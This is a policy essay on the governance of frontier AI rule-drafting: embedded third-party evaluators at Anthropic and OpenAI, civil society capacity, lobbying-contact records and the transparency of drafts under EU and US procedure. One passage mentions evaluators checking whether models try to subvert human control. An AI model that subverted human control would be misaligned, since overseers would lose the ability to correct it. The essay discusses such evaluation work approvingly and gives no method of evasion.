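For the next, deeper assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators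 had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The access produced findings that outsiders could not have reached. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But after reading the private version, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

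Anyone who wants to use these findings has to trust METR. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic in November for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish the assessment did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private.

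Byrne has the better argument. Commercial secrecy justifies withholding the evidence from rival labs, but not from a parliamentary committee, which doesn't compete with them. The same is true of a drafting body, which should decide before an evaluator starts work who may read the full evidence.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.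 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most precise account of the terms. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member, and the staff have six weeks. OpenAI also decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

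Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This helps keep rumours from being reported as findings, but it gives the company some control over whether its staff's disclosures are published.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the assessors could speak freely only to employees on an approved list and could not read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. By 4 December Apollo itself was complaining. Its head of research said in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part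 of one model's training".

None of these evaluators had the job of checking a claim about a draft rule, but they could do it under different terms. The drafting body would have to choose the questions, because a lab that sets the scope can leave out the ten-week figure. The lab also shouldn't make the final decision on its own redactions. The full report should go to a few named drafters under a duty of confidentiality.

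OpenAI has already accepted something close to that last condition. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a lab can evidently allow a supervisory body to see an unredacted report. The drafters of a public rule have at least as much reason to see such reports.

Even with better terms, embedded evaluators fail as a safeguard if the labs cooperate only when it suits them, because the labs grant access and can withdraw it. Giving evaluators a legal right of entry would make more difference than funding them. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them, including their funding, access and independence.

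### Paying for people to take part

To use this evidence, civil society groups need time to read and answer drafts. Among the groups the EU funds to work on standards, ANEC (consumers) receives an average of EUR 1.37 million a year, ECOS (environmental groups) EUR 833,000 and ETUC (trade unions) EUR 366,000.

Grant size is a poor guide to how active each group is on AI. According to the European Commission, ANEC has experts in every working group of the European AI committee, while ECOS seems mostly to monitor the work. ETUC, with the smallest grant, leads the task group on inclusiveness. The Commission also notes that long procedures and a lack of standardisation skills hold these groups back, problems that more funding would fix only slowly.

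A careful participant in all four working groups of a code of practice might spend roughly 384 hours over three drafts. This assumes that, for each group, they spend 6 hours per draft reading the text and comparing it with the last one, 12 researching disputed points, 10 writing comments and agreeing them with colleagues, and 4 preparing for and attending a session. That is 32 hours per group, or 128 per draft.

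These hours are guesses, but the deadlines are the ones used for the EU's code. Participants had about 35 working days to respond to the drafts, excluding 24 December to 1 January and the day each draft came out. This assumes that everyone can spend half of a seven-hour day on the code.

| Draft | Working days | Hours needed | NGO with one officer | NGO with two officers | Lab team of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
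| First | 10 | 128 | 35 | 70 | 210 |
| Second | 12 | 128 | 42 | 84 | 252 |
| Third | 13 | 128 | 45.5 | 91 | 273 |
| Total | 35 | 384 | 122.5 | 245 | 735 |

An organisation with one officer has about a third of the time it needs, which is enough to follow one working group properly. An organisation with two has almost two-thirds. The lab's team has nearly twice the time it needs and can use the extra time to meet with ministries.

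The NGO with one officer is 261.5 hours short. Covering those hours at EUR 60 an hour would cost less than EUR 16,000, only about 4 percent of ETUC's average grant. But nobody can hire and train a specialist during a ten-day comment period, so the money has to fund permanent staff.

Four small organisations could also share the work by taking one working group each. Each would then need 32 hours per draft, which one officer could manage in the 35 hours available for the first draft. They would have to find each other without a list of participants.

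However, an hour of research is more useful to a lab than to an NGO. A lab's lawyer who wants to know how long a test takes can ask one of the lab's engineers. The NGO's officer can spend all 12 research hours on the same question and find nothing, because the answer isn't public. Funding therefore helps most with arguments about law, rights and wording, and with noticing when a lab's claim needs checking.

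### A rule for claims nobody can check

Drafters will still face claims they can't check before the deadline, and they need a rule for handling them. A sensible one is that a lab's claim of infeasibility can change the text only if the lab shows its evidence to an independent reviewer chosen by the drafting body.

Suppose the lab says that its biological weapons test takes ten weeks. It would put the claim in writing, name the requirement it objects to and let the reviewer see the logs of its last three tests in confidence. The logs might show that each test did take ten weeks, but that the lab spent six of them waiting for an outside contractor. The reviewer could then publish the finding that the lab's claim was true but the test could take four weeks if the lab didn't have to wait, without revealing anything about the test itself.

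The evidence has to be something a reviewer can examine, so a lab's opinion of itself would not be enough. For an evaluation, Paskov and colleagues suggest including the method, the number of runs and enough detail about the software for somebody else to repeat it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a February 2026 report in which Anthropic based a judgement about its models' abilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A reviewer could interview those staff but could not reproduce the experience behind their answers.

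Sometimes the reviewer will see everything and still be unsure. METR found that much of the evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and Cotra's warning about the lack of settled methods applies here too. When the evidence is unclear, drafters could borrow JECFA's temporary limit by allowing labs a longer interval between tests for a year, after which a shorter interval would apply unless the labs had produced better data.

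A true claim could fail because a lab had good reasons to keep its evidence secret. Details of a biological weapons test are dangerous, so the reviewer for that claim should come from a government institute with security clearance. If the reason is commercial, a reviewer bound by confidentiality should be enough. The lab can keep its claim from failing by showing its evidence, but the public cannot protect itself against a false claim that nobody checked. A small provider with few records could offer simpler evidence, such as invoices.

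Drafters could abuse the rule by writing an unreasonable requirement and leaving the labs to disprove it, so they should first publish their reasons for each requirement. An academic who says that the test takes three weeks should also have to show the reviewer why.

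## Recording and limiting private contacts

A reviewer can check the ten-week claim only if somebody has written it down. If a lab's policy director mentions the figure to a chair on the phone, the chair may soften the rule on repeat tests without anyone else learning why. A drafting body therefore needs rules for bilateral contacts, meaning meetings, calls and messages between its members and a single interested party.

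### What private meetings are for

Drafters have sensible reasons to meet people privately. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, lists several in Recommendation 2014-4. People speak more candidly face to face, and officials can ask follow-up questions. A private conversation may be the only way to get sensitive information. For example, a lab won't explain in front of its rivals how far its model can help someone grow a pathogen. Meetings also save time, since a twenty-minute call can clear up a misunderstanding that would take a week by letter.

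*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) quotes an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency who feared that, without early help from industry, the agency would end up "writing rules that are ridiculous".

They also quote a company official who led a team that spent about nine months writing a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and gave it to the EPA before the agency had really started work. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact". Lobbyists may overrate their own work, but anyone who commented later may have been arguing about details of a structure that one company had proposed.

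### From *Home Box Office* to *Sierra Club*

American courts have argued about these contacts for decades. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on them in *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*. The FCC had been deciding which films and sports events pay television could show, and broadcasters and cable companies both had a lot of money at stake.

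The court ordered the FCC to list its private contacts, and the list ran to more than 60 pages. Between October 1974, when oral argument ended, and March 1975, when the FCC adopted its first set of rules, broadcasters met its staff about 18 times and cable companies about 9 times. Film and sports interests had five meetings each, and the public interest groups in the case had none. In one private meeting, broadcasters described the kind of regulation they "could live with". In the court's view, the public discussion was a sham if the FCC had relied on that position and broadcasters had not revealed it in their public comments.

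The judges said they could not tell how far the meetings had changed the rules. They objected that the FCC might have one record for the public and another for people "in the know". Once an agency has published a proposed rule, they said, its officials should refuse to discuss the substance privately with interested parties. If a contact happens anyway, the agency must immediately put any document it received, or a summary of the conversation, in the public file. The agency generally did not need to record contacts before publication unless it based its rule on what it had heard.

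In response, EPA advised its rule-writers to avoid private conversations about a proposed rule where they could. They were to record any they couldn't avoid, including phone calls, in a detailed memo filed as if it were a public comment.

The D.C. Circuit retreated four years later in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a case about the EPA's limits on sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations. The Environmental Defense Fund complained about contacts after the comment period had closed, including nine meetings. Some of the meetings involved the coal industry or Senator Byrd, who was worried about the effect on coal reserves, and one involved the President.

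The court upheld the EPA's procedure. By then the Supreme Court had told judges not to impose procedures that Congress had not required, and Congress had not banned these contacts. The judges also distinguished general policy from decisions that allocate a valuable privilege among competing claimants, where secrecy is more clearly unfair. They thought continuing contact with industry and others helps an agency win support and gather information.

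Instead of banning private contacts, the court relied on a Clean Air Act rule that the EPA could not base its final decision on information missing from the public file (the docket). The EPA might therefore have to record a conversation that supplied information central to the decision. But the EPA itself decided which conversations were that important, which is a weakness because it might want to hide them.

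An AI code formally resembles the sulphur dioxide rule because it is a general policy. But its strictest part binds only about five frontier labs, so the drafters' meetings could easily resemble the FCC's, with a few well-known companies contacting them in the last weeks and nobody else taking part.

### What applies in the United States in 2026

Recommendation 2014-4 is a reasonable compromise between the two rulings. It advises against any restriction on private contacts before an agency publishes its proposal. Afterwards, the agency should disclose who took part in each substantive conversation, when and where it happened, and what they discussed. An agency that cannot meet everyone who asks should consider holding a public meeting. If it wants to rely on significant new information that arrives after comments close, it should disclose the information and consider reopening the comment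 period.

None of this binds agencies. The main statute on rulemaking still has no general ban on private contacts in notice-and-comment proceedings, so each agency's own policy matters a great deal.

A separate rule covers the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews significant rules under Executive Order 12866 of 1993. According to OIRA's *Regulatory Review Disclosure*, when its head or a delegate meets outsiders about a rule under review, the office publishes the subject, date and participants. It does not have to publish what anyone asked for, but the list is still useful for seeing who gets meetings. Wagner and colleagues cite a study that found 56 percent of OIRA's meetings on rules were with industry alone and 10 percent with public interest groups alone.

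The system was still running in August 2026, when OIRA's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* included links to view and request meetings on a rule OIRA had received on August 20. An order printed in the Federal Register (2025) extended OIRA's review to independent agencies, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must now submit its rules.

JD Supra's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation* describes an October 2025 memo that cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 14 for repealing rules the government considers plainly unlawful, and to 28 for other deregulation backed by a factual record. A small group that hears about such a repeal on day ten has four days to get a meeting.

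All these rules assume that an agency is making a regulation. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many of its details remain confidential. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics watchdog has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. If officials agree on safety measures with labs outside formal rulemaking, there may be no docket in which to file a summary.

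### The EPA's air toxics rules

The best numbers on early contacts come from Wagner and colleagues, who studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution issued between 1994 and 2009. Each rule covered a different industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. Law students sorted the contacts listed in each docket's index by date, type and sender. They then read the EPA's own account of the significant comments and classified each resulting change as weakening or strengthening the rule.

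| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal came out | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |

Industry had 120 informal contacts with the EPA for every one from a public interest group. It had another 86 exchanges per rule in reply to the agency's formal requests. Counting state governments, the EPA averaged 178 contacts per rule before it published a proposal.

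After publication, the EPA made about 13 significant changes per rule in response to comments, and 83 percent of those changes weakened the rule. Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56.

The study can't show that early meetings led to weak rules, since the correlation involves only formal comments. Nobody could measure the effect of early contacts, because industry was often involved before the first draft existed and there was nothing to compare the proposal with. Weakening changes also rose with the number of comments from public interest groups, so part of the pattern may be that contentious rules attract more comments and more changes.

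The students also assumed that weakening changes came from industry, because the EPA rarely named the commenters. They could not reliably tell large changes from small ones, and they often disagreed about how to classify a change. Some of the changes may have corrected mistakes.

The early imbalance is much harder to explain away. The EPA did not have to log contacts before publication, so the true totals are probably higher, but former employees said the logs did not favour one side. The imbalance weakens the case for Recommendation 2014-4, which advises leaving early contacts unrestricted because they seem less harmful. In these 90 rules, public interest groups were almost entirely absent at that stage.

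A body drafting AI rules should start logging private contacts on the day it appoints its first chair. In the EU, the providers' first workshop with the chairs took place before anyone outside had seen a draft.

### Log it, publish it or refuse it

The weakest kind of rule requires officials to list their meetings. From 2014 to 2024, the European Commission's directors-general published the date, subject and organisation for each meeting with a lobbyist. Lobbyists describe themselves, their clients and their spending in the EU's Transparency Register. Published meeting lists let outsiders count contacts. SOMO reports that in the first half of 2025 Big Tech companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day on average, and that AI was the most common topic. But an academic reading such a list can't tell whether a company asked for a longer testing interval or only introduced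 its new office head.

A stronger rule also makes officials publish what was discussed. In its April 2025 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission (2025) describes a decision that has applied since 1 January 2025. All Commission staff with management functions may meet lobbyists only if they are registered, and must publish minutes within two weeks.

This is a big improvement, and it took effect halfway through the drafting of the code for general-purpose AI. But it covers only managers at the Commission. The code's chairs were outside experts, so a lab could have discussed the wording of a measure with them, or with a junior official in the AI Office, without triggering the duty to publish minutes.

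The strictest rule on contact with an industry comes from the World Health Organization's tobacco control convention, to which the EU has been a party since 2005. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. Under its guidelines, they should interact with the industry only when "strictly necessary" to regulate it effectively.

The Commission applied this rule badly. The European Ombudsman examined its contacts with tobacco lobbyists in 2020 and 2021. The health department published all its meetings, and the tax department later did the same, but other departments had no such policy. Minutes of some meetings were missing. The Ombudsman found one case in which the Commission had turned down a meeting as unnecessary, and concluded that officials rarely considered whether a meeting was needed. In December 2023, eighteen years after the EU joined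 the convention, the Ombudsman ruled that the lack of a consistent approach was maladministration.

The Commission then asked 46 departments and services how exposed they were to tobacco lobbying, and 40 replied. The digital department, which contains the AI Office, was among the six that did not. Apart from health and tax, seven departments reported some likely exposure, which they described as limited or negligible. The Commission responded with a "toolbox" of measures for departments to consider, so they could still apply different rules.

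### Why the tobacco rule doesn't fit AI

The tobacco guidelines are based on the idea that the industry's interests cannot be reconciled with public health, because governments want people to stop buying its product. By contrast, governments mostly want people to use AI safely, and labs also have reasons to keep their models from helping someone build a weapon. Governments and labs still have plenty to discuss, because they disagree about cost, speed and who should check the models.

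Officials can also learn about cigarettes without the manufacturer's help, by buying a packet and testing it or by reading decades of independent medical research. They often can't do this with frontier models, so a rule that allowed only "strictly necessary" meetings would still allow most technical meetings. If only the lab knows how long its test takes, for example, officials need to talk to the lab. The rule would therefore restrict labs least on the questions where they have the most power.

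A narrower rule would still be useful. Before accepting a private meeting, a drafter would have to record what the party knows that it can't say in public, and why a letter would not be enough. This would allow a meeting with an engineer who needs to explain a dangerous test, but not with a lobbyist who wants to explain that the test is expensive, because the company can put that in a public comment.

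The drafting body should also stop accepting requests for meetings once comments on the last public draft have closed. It could still call someone with a question, but it would publish the answer and allow a few days for replies. For the EU's code, the period between the close of comments and the final text lasted more than three months.

### A usable contact record

For each contact, the drafting body needs to record who took part, who they work for, who else is paying them, when the contact happened and who asked for it. The record should also include the clause and draft version discussed, the change requested, the reasons given, any documents shared and the drafters' reply. Phone calls need the same record as meetings, and so do conference conversations in which the draft comes up.

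The Commission's two-week limit for publishing minutes is too long for this process. In a two-week comment period, like the one for the first draft of the EU's code, minutes of a meeting held on the opening day could appear on the day comments close. A limit of five working days would be better. If a record comes out in the last week of a comment period, everyone should get an extra week to reply to it.

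Here is an invented example, using the biological weapons test. A real record would give people's names.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and form | Tuesday 2 March 2027, video call, 35 minutes |
| Requested by | Lab A |
| For the lab | Head of European policy; one biosecurity engineer |
| For the drafting body | Vice-chair of the testing group; one staff member, taking notes |
| Other interests | Lab A belongs to Trade Association B, which commented on the same clause on 24 February |
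| Why in private | The engineer described parts of the test that could help an attacker |
| Clause | Second draft, measure 4.3: repeat the test after every major update |
| Change requested | Repeat it once every two years |
| Reasons given | The test takes ten weeks, and a repeat would find nothing new |
| Documents | Two-page note, attached; logs of the last three tests, sent in confidence to the independent reviewer |
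| Drafters' reply | No commitment; they will wait for the reviewer's report |
| Publication | Friday 5 March 2027; replies welcome until 19 March |

This record lets people challenge the claim that the test takes ten weeks, though it doesn't establish whether the claim is true. An academic who runs a similar test in three weeks now knows to write in. A former employee may remember how much of that time was spent waiting for a contractor, and a rival lab may have given a different figure to another regulator.

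The published record includes what a lab requests but leaves out its evidence, which may well be secret. Labs will object that publication exposes trade secrets, but a company that wants to change a public rule can't reasonably claim that its request is confidential.

The loss of candour is a better objection. An engineer who would privately admit that her employer's test is poor may keep quiet if her name will appear beside the remark. She could talk to the independent reviewer in confidence, but some useful frankness would probably still disappear.

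The paperwork is manageable. If drafting a code involved 178 contacts, the average for an EPA air toxics rule before its proposal, recording them at half an hour each would take one person 89 hours, or a little over two weeks. Recommendation 2014-4 would let the outside party write the summary of a contact. For AI, it is safer for the drafting body's staff to write it and give the lab two days to attach a correction.

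A record-keeping duty also needs a penalty. If an unrecorded contact is discovered, the drafting body could reopen comments on the clause concerned. A lab that wanted the text settled would then have a reason to make sure its meetings were recorded.

### Contacts that move elsewhere

A company can avoid having its private contacts recorded by talking to someone who doesn't have to keep a record, most easily an official outside the drafting team. For example, a ministry official or a commissioner's adviser might hear a lab's case and later tell the drafters that there is "concern" about measure 4.3. American lawyers call such a go-between a conduit. A footnote in *Sierra Club v. Costle* mentions Justice Department advice that White House economic advisers should summarise the comments they receive from outsiders about a particular rule in its public file. An AI drafting body can copy this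 by asking every official who raises a clause which interested parties have spoken to them about it, and recording the answer.

The same rule should apply to contractors. Wagner and colleagues noticed that on some EPA rules the agency's contractor seemed to have far more discussions with interest groups than EPA staff did.

Contacts with trade associations are a little harder to handle. SOMO reports that the Connected Commerce Council sent voting recommendations to members of the European Parliament in the name of small businesses during negotiations on an earlier EU technology law. When journalists contacted the businesses, most did not remember signing. Google had funded the group's work in the EU, and the group said it disclosed the partnership on its website. Another association, ACT, gets most of its money from Apple but denies that sponsors have any say in its positions.

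The drafting body can require any association to name the regulated companies among its members and funders, and list them in the record. It can also group contacts by company, so that a lab that met the chairs twice directly and four times through associations is listed with six contacts. Officials can do this without any knowledge of AI, but a company could still work through an ally it doesn't pay, and the record wouldn't show the connection.

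Private contacts through foreign governments are the hardest to control. In April 2025, for example, the Commission confirmed that it had received a letter from the US mission opposing the EU's code, according to Kroet. The Transparency Register does not cover foreign diplomatic missions, and Recommendation 2014-4 does not cover contacts with foreign governments. The Commission can't refuse to open a letter from Washington, and it may have diplomatic reasons not to publish one.

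The drafting body could still publish a short summary listing each clause a government objects to and the reasons given. If the Commission won't allow even that, the chairs should not see the letter. Withholding it from them would be only a partial safeguard, because the Commission has to approve the code and can ask for changes itself. So the duty to record should also cover the commissioner responsible, the commissioner's advisers and the officials who will judge the final text.

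Records still deal with information much better than with pressure. The judges in *Sierra Club v. Costle* conceded that undisclosed prodding by a president could change the outcome while the public file still supported the final rule, and that courts could not police this. They also cited an earlier case in which a congressman threatened to withhold money for Washington's subway unless the transport secretary approved a bridge. Under that case, the approval would be invalid if the secretary had based any part of it on the threat, because Congress had not made subway money a reason to build a bridge.

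Proving such a link is hard. The Environmental Defense Fund pointed to a newspaper report that Senator Byrd had hinted that the administration needed his support on an arms control treaty, but the court did not think a single report was enough. A drafting body can adopt the principle without proving anything in court. It would have to justify every change with a reason that is relevant under the AI Act, which would rule out a threat of tariffs as a justification.

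## Giving everyone the same draft at the same time

A public record of Lab A's request on measure 4.3 helps an academic only if the lab and the academic are reading the same version of the measure. If the lab has this week's wording and the academic has last month's, the academic may spend the whole comment period objecting to a sentence that is no longer in the draft. A drafting body therefore has to control who sees each version and when.

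### What an early copy is worth

Participants had ten working days to respond to the first draft of the EU's code, so anyone who got it a week early would have had 50% more time. The extra week would have helped a digital rights group with one officer much more than a lab with six people on the code, which already had more hours than it needed.

Labs gain more from learning which provisions are still undecided. Working drafts often contain two alternative wordings, or a number the drafters haven't chosen. A company that knows the testing interval hasn't been settled can concentrate on it, brief a sympathetic ministry and ignore the rest. Everyone else divides their time across the whole document, including clauses the drafters stopped discussing weeks ago.

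A company that sees a draft alone, after the others have finished commenting, also gets the last word. It can tell the chairs that the test takes ten weeks when nobody who runs a faster one is there to answer. If the chairs believe the company and change the draft, the academics find out when they read the final text.

### Working in public at the IETF

At the IETF, authors submit a working document, called an Internet-Draft, to a public archive, and anyone can read it from then on. The archive keeps every numbered version, even after a draft expires, and the IETF's website can show the differences between two versions side by side. Working groups debate on mailing lists with public archives. For about two weeks before each IETF meeting, the system accepts no new drafts, so authors can't arrive with a text that nobody has had time to read.

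Before approving a document, the steering group announces a "last call" for comments, which normally lasts two weeks for a working group's text. If the text changes a lot afterwards, the steering group can order another last call. Even during final copy-editing, an author who wants to change the technical content needs an Area Director's approval.

Some work still happens in private. Engineers at one company can spend a year on a draft before submitting it, and people strike compromises over dinner. But a compromise doesn't count until the working group accepts it on its mailing list.

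In the group on AI preferences, a small publisher could read each proposed definition at the same time as Google, but it still had to guess how Google used the publisher's pages.

### Logical outgrowth in the United States

US agencies usually publish only two versions of a rule, the proposal and the final text. The two can differ, since otherwise asking for comments would be pointless. Courts limit the difference by requiring the final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal. They ask whether readers of the proposal should have expected the agency might make the change, and so had a fair chance to comment on it.

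In 2002, the EPA proposed that authorities issuing air pollution permits should check whether each plant's monitoring was good enough and add to it where necessary. The final rule, issued in 2004, interpreted the same provision the opposite way. Environmental groups sued, and in *Environmental Integrity Project v. EPA* (2005) the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down, calling this kind of reversal a "surprise switcheroo".

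The doctrine protects companies too. In 1985 another appeals court sided with chocolate makers against the Department of Agriculture, which had removed flavoured milk from a food programme for mothers and young children. The department's proposal had discussed sugar in cereals and juice but left flavoured milk on the list, so the court ordered the department to reopen comments.

The doctrine is weakest when an agency drops a protection it had proposed, which is where AI drafters would need it most. *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007) concerned a Labor Department proposal to extend wage protection to some home care workers, which the department withdrew without a new round of comments. The Supreme Court found the withdrawal foreseeable, because anyone reading a proposal knows that the agency may decide against it.

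Labs mostly want drafters to remove provisions. Between the last public draft of the EU's code and the final text, the chairs dropped the duty to find out whether a dataset's supplier had followed robots.txt. American law doesn't apply to the code, but that deletion would probably have been acceptable under the reasoning in *Coke*. An AI drafting body needs a stricter rule that treats deleting a duty like any other change.

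### Closed drafts at ISO and CEN-CENELEC

ISO, CEN and CENELEC all keep working documents inside the committee. The European Commission quotes the European rule that working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. Under a code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes may not reveal who else took part, or who those people work for, without their consent. CEN and CENELEC keep the minutes on an internal platform. In a reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) gave data protection and copyright as reasons for not sharing them with the public.

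Outsiders normally see the text only once, after the committee has finished its draft. CEN and CENELEC then hold a public enquiry, and anyone can comment through their national body. The draft standard on bias reached this stage in October 2026, more than three years after the Commission first asked for AI standards. Napolitano (2026) points out in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* that standards like this one will in effect settle what companies must do to count as fair.

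As the Commission says in response to complaints about access, anyone interested can ask to take part through their national body and read the documents there. But membership can cost money, and a member who spots a problem can't show the page to an outside expert. Large companies already have people on the committee who can follow each version as it changes. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory had counted at least three from Google and two from Amazon.

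ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to keep outsiders informed, but it can't tell them much because all ongoing projects are confidential. It refers readers to their national body for details.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry into the AI standards

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management standards, and for the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied in August that its digital department did not receive agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing who the experts worked for. By then Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened case 1974/2025 on 26 September.

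The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the work on them. In 2024, in a case mainly about toy safety standards, it ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the drafting had to be open as well. It wanted the Commission to publish the names of the experts' employers and the consultants' clients, along with the minutes and working documents.

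European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened the inquiry with *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter containing 13 questions. The Commission had earlier denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce and how they produce it, and Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings. She also observed that these standards involve technical choices as well as discretionary ones about safety and fundamental rights.

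In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail but refused to open up the drafting. It argued that a harmonised standard has legal effect only once the EU cites it in the Official Journal, because only then are companies that follow it presumed to comply. On this view, drafts and the minutes, agendas and experts' contributions behind them are not law, so the 2024 judgment does not cover them. The Commission also argued that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, so EU law on access to documents requires it to refuse unless there is an overriding public interest. It added that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and that member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after citation.

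The Commission may well be right about the 2024 judgment, but that judgment established one reason for disclosure, and there may be others. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on drafting documents and asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission has to require more openness.

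Under the Commission's argument, the public also gains the right to read a text only when it is too late to change it. According to Napolitano, the EU cited the first AI Act standard, on quality management, on 14 October 2026. The public now has a strong claim to read that standard, but this doesn't help anyone who wanted to object to an earlier draft.

The commercial argument for confidentiality is stronger for draft standards than for minutes or agendas. National bodies earn money by selling standards, and people might read a nearly finished draft instead of buying the final version. Reading a meeting's agenda is very unlikely to stop anyone from buying a standard.

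The Commission's claim not to hold the documents is also a little odd. Five officials in the AI Office's regulation unit, and a few others, have logins to the committee's folders, so Commission staff could presumably read the minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory had requested. The claim may still be legally correct, since the platform belongs to CEN and ISO. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to reconsider its answer, but it didn't.

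European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the finished standards, and is working to involve more civil society groups. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to push the standards bodies to be more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

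The suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC can keep their drafts closed in the meantime. The Commission has some leverage, though. Its request for the AI standards already requires the two bodies to report every six months, including on how they have helped smaller groups take part. The Commission could also require them to publish drafts and minutes, either in its next request or as a condition of their EU funding. CEN and CENELEC could refuse the request, which would leave companies waiting even longer for standards.

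The Commission may also have weakened its own argument that unfinished texts have no legal effect. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission's October 2026 proposal on standard-setting would let companies use interim outputs to help show that they comply with the law. The argument will be harder to make if those outputs include unfinished texts, which depends on what the final regulation counts as an interim output.

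### The dispute over the code's last version

The most serious allegation of unequal access concerns the code for general-purpose AI. On 30 June 2025, ten days before the final text came out, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a small set of leading US companies "exclusive access to the latest version of the text" and held bilateral meetings with them.

Nemitz and Oueslati don't give a source for this. Nemitz had been a director at the Commission and retired that year, and Oueslati works on the AI Act at a think tank, so they may well have heard it from someone who knew. But they were also urging the Commission to resist the companies. Nobody else seems to have confirmed the claim publicly, and the Commission doesn't seem to have answered it. Its denial of "structural favouring" came two months earlier, in response to the report on the provider workshops.

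The text alone doesn't show whether the providers' private access influenced the chairs. Between March and July the chairs dropped the robots.txt check, which suited the providers, but they also gave fundamental rights more weight in identifying risks, which the providers had opposed. Private access could explain the first change but hardly the second.

One possible innocent explanation is that the Commission wanted signatures, and no company will promise to sign a text it hasn't read. That is a good reason to show companies a near-final version, but the Commission could have published it for everyone on the same day. A list of who received each version, and when, would have quickly settled the dispute.

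### Reasons for keeping a draft closed

The best argument for closed drafts is that drafters need to speak candidly and try out bad ideas. If the press reports every rough sentence about open-source models the same day, the chairs will spend their time defending sentences they were about to delete, or stop writing rough ideas down. The IPCC keeps its drafts confidential while it works and publishes them afterwards.

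The risk of leaks justifies keeping a rough draft within the drafting team, but not showing it to a lab, whose staff are more likely to lobby on a rough idea than a professor is to leak it to the press. Once any interested party has a copy, the drafters have lost the benefit of secrecy and should give the other participants a copy too.

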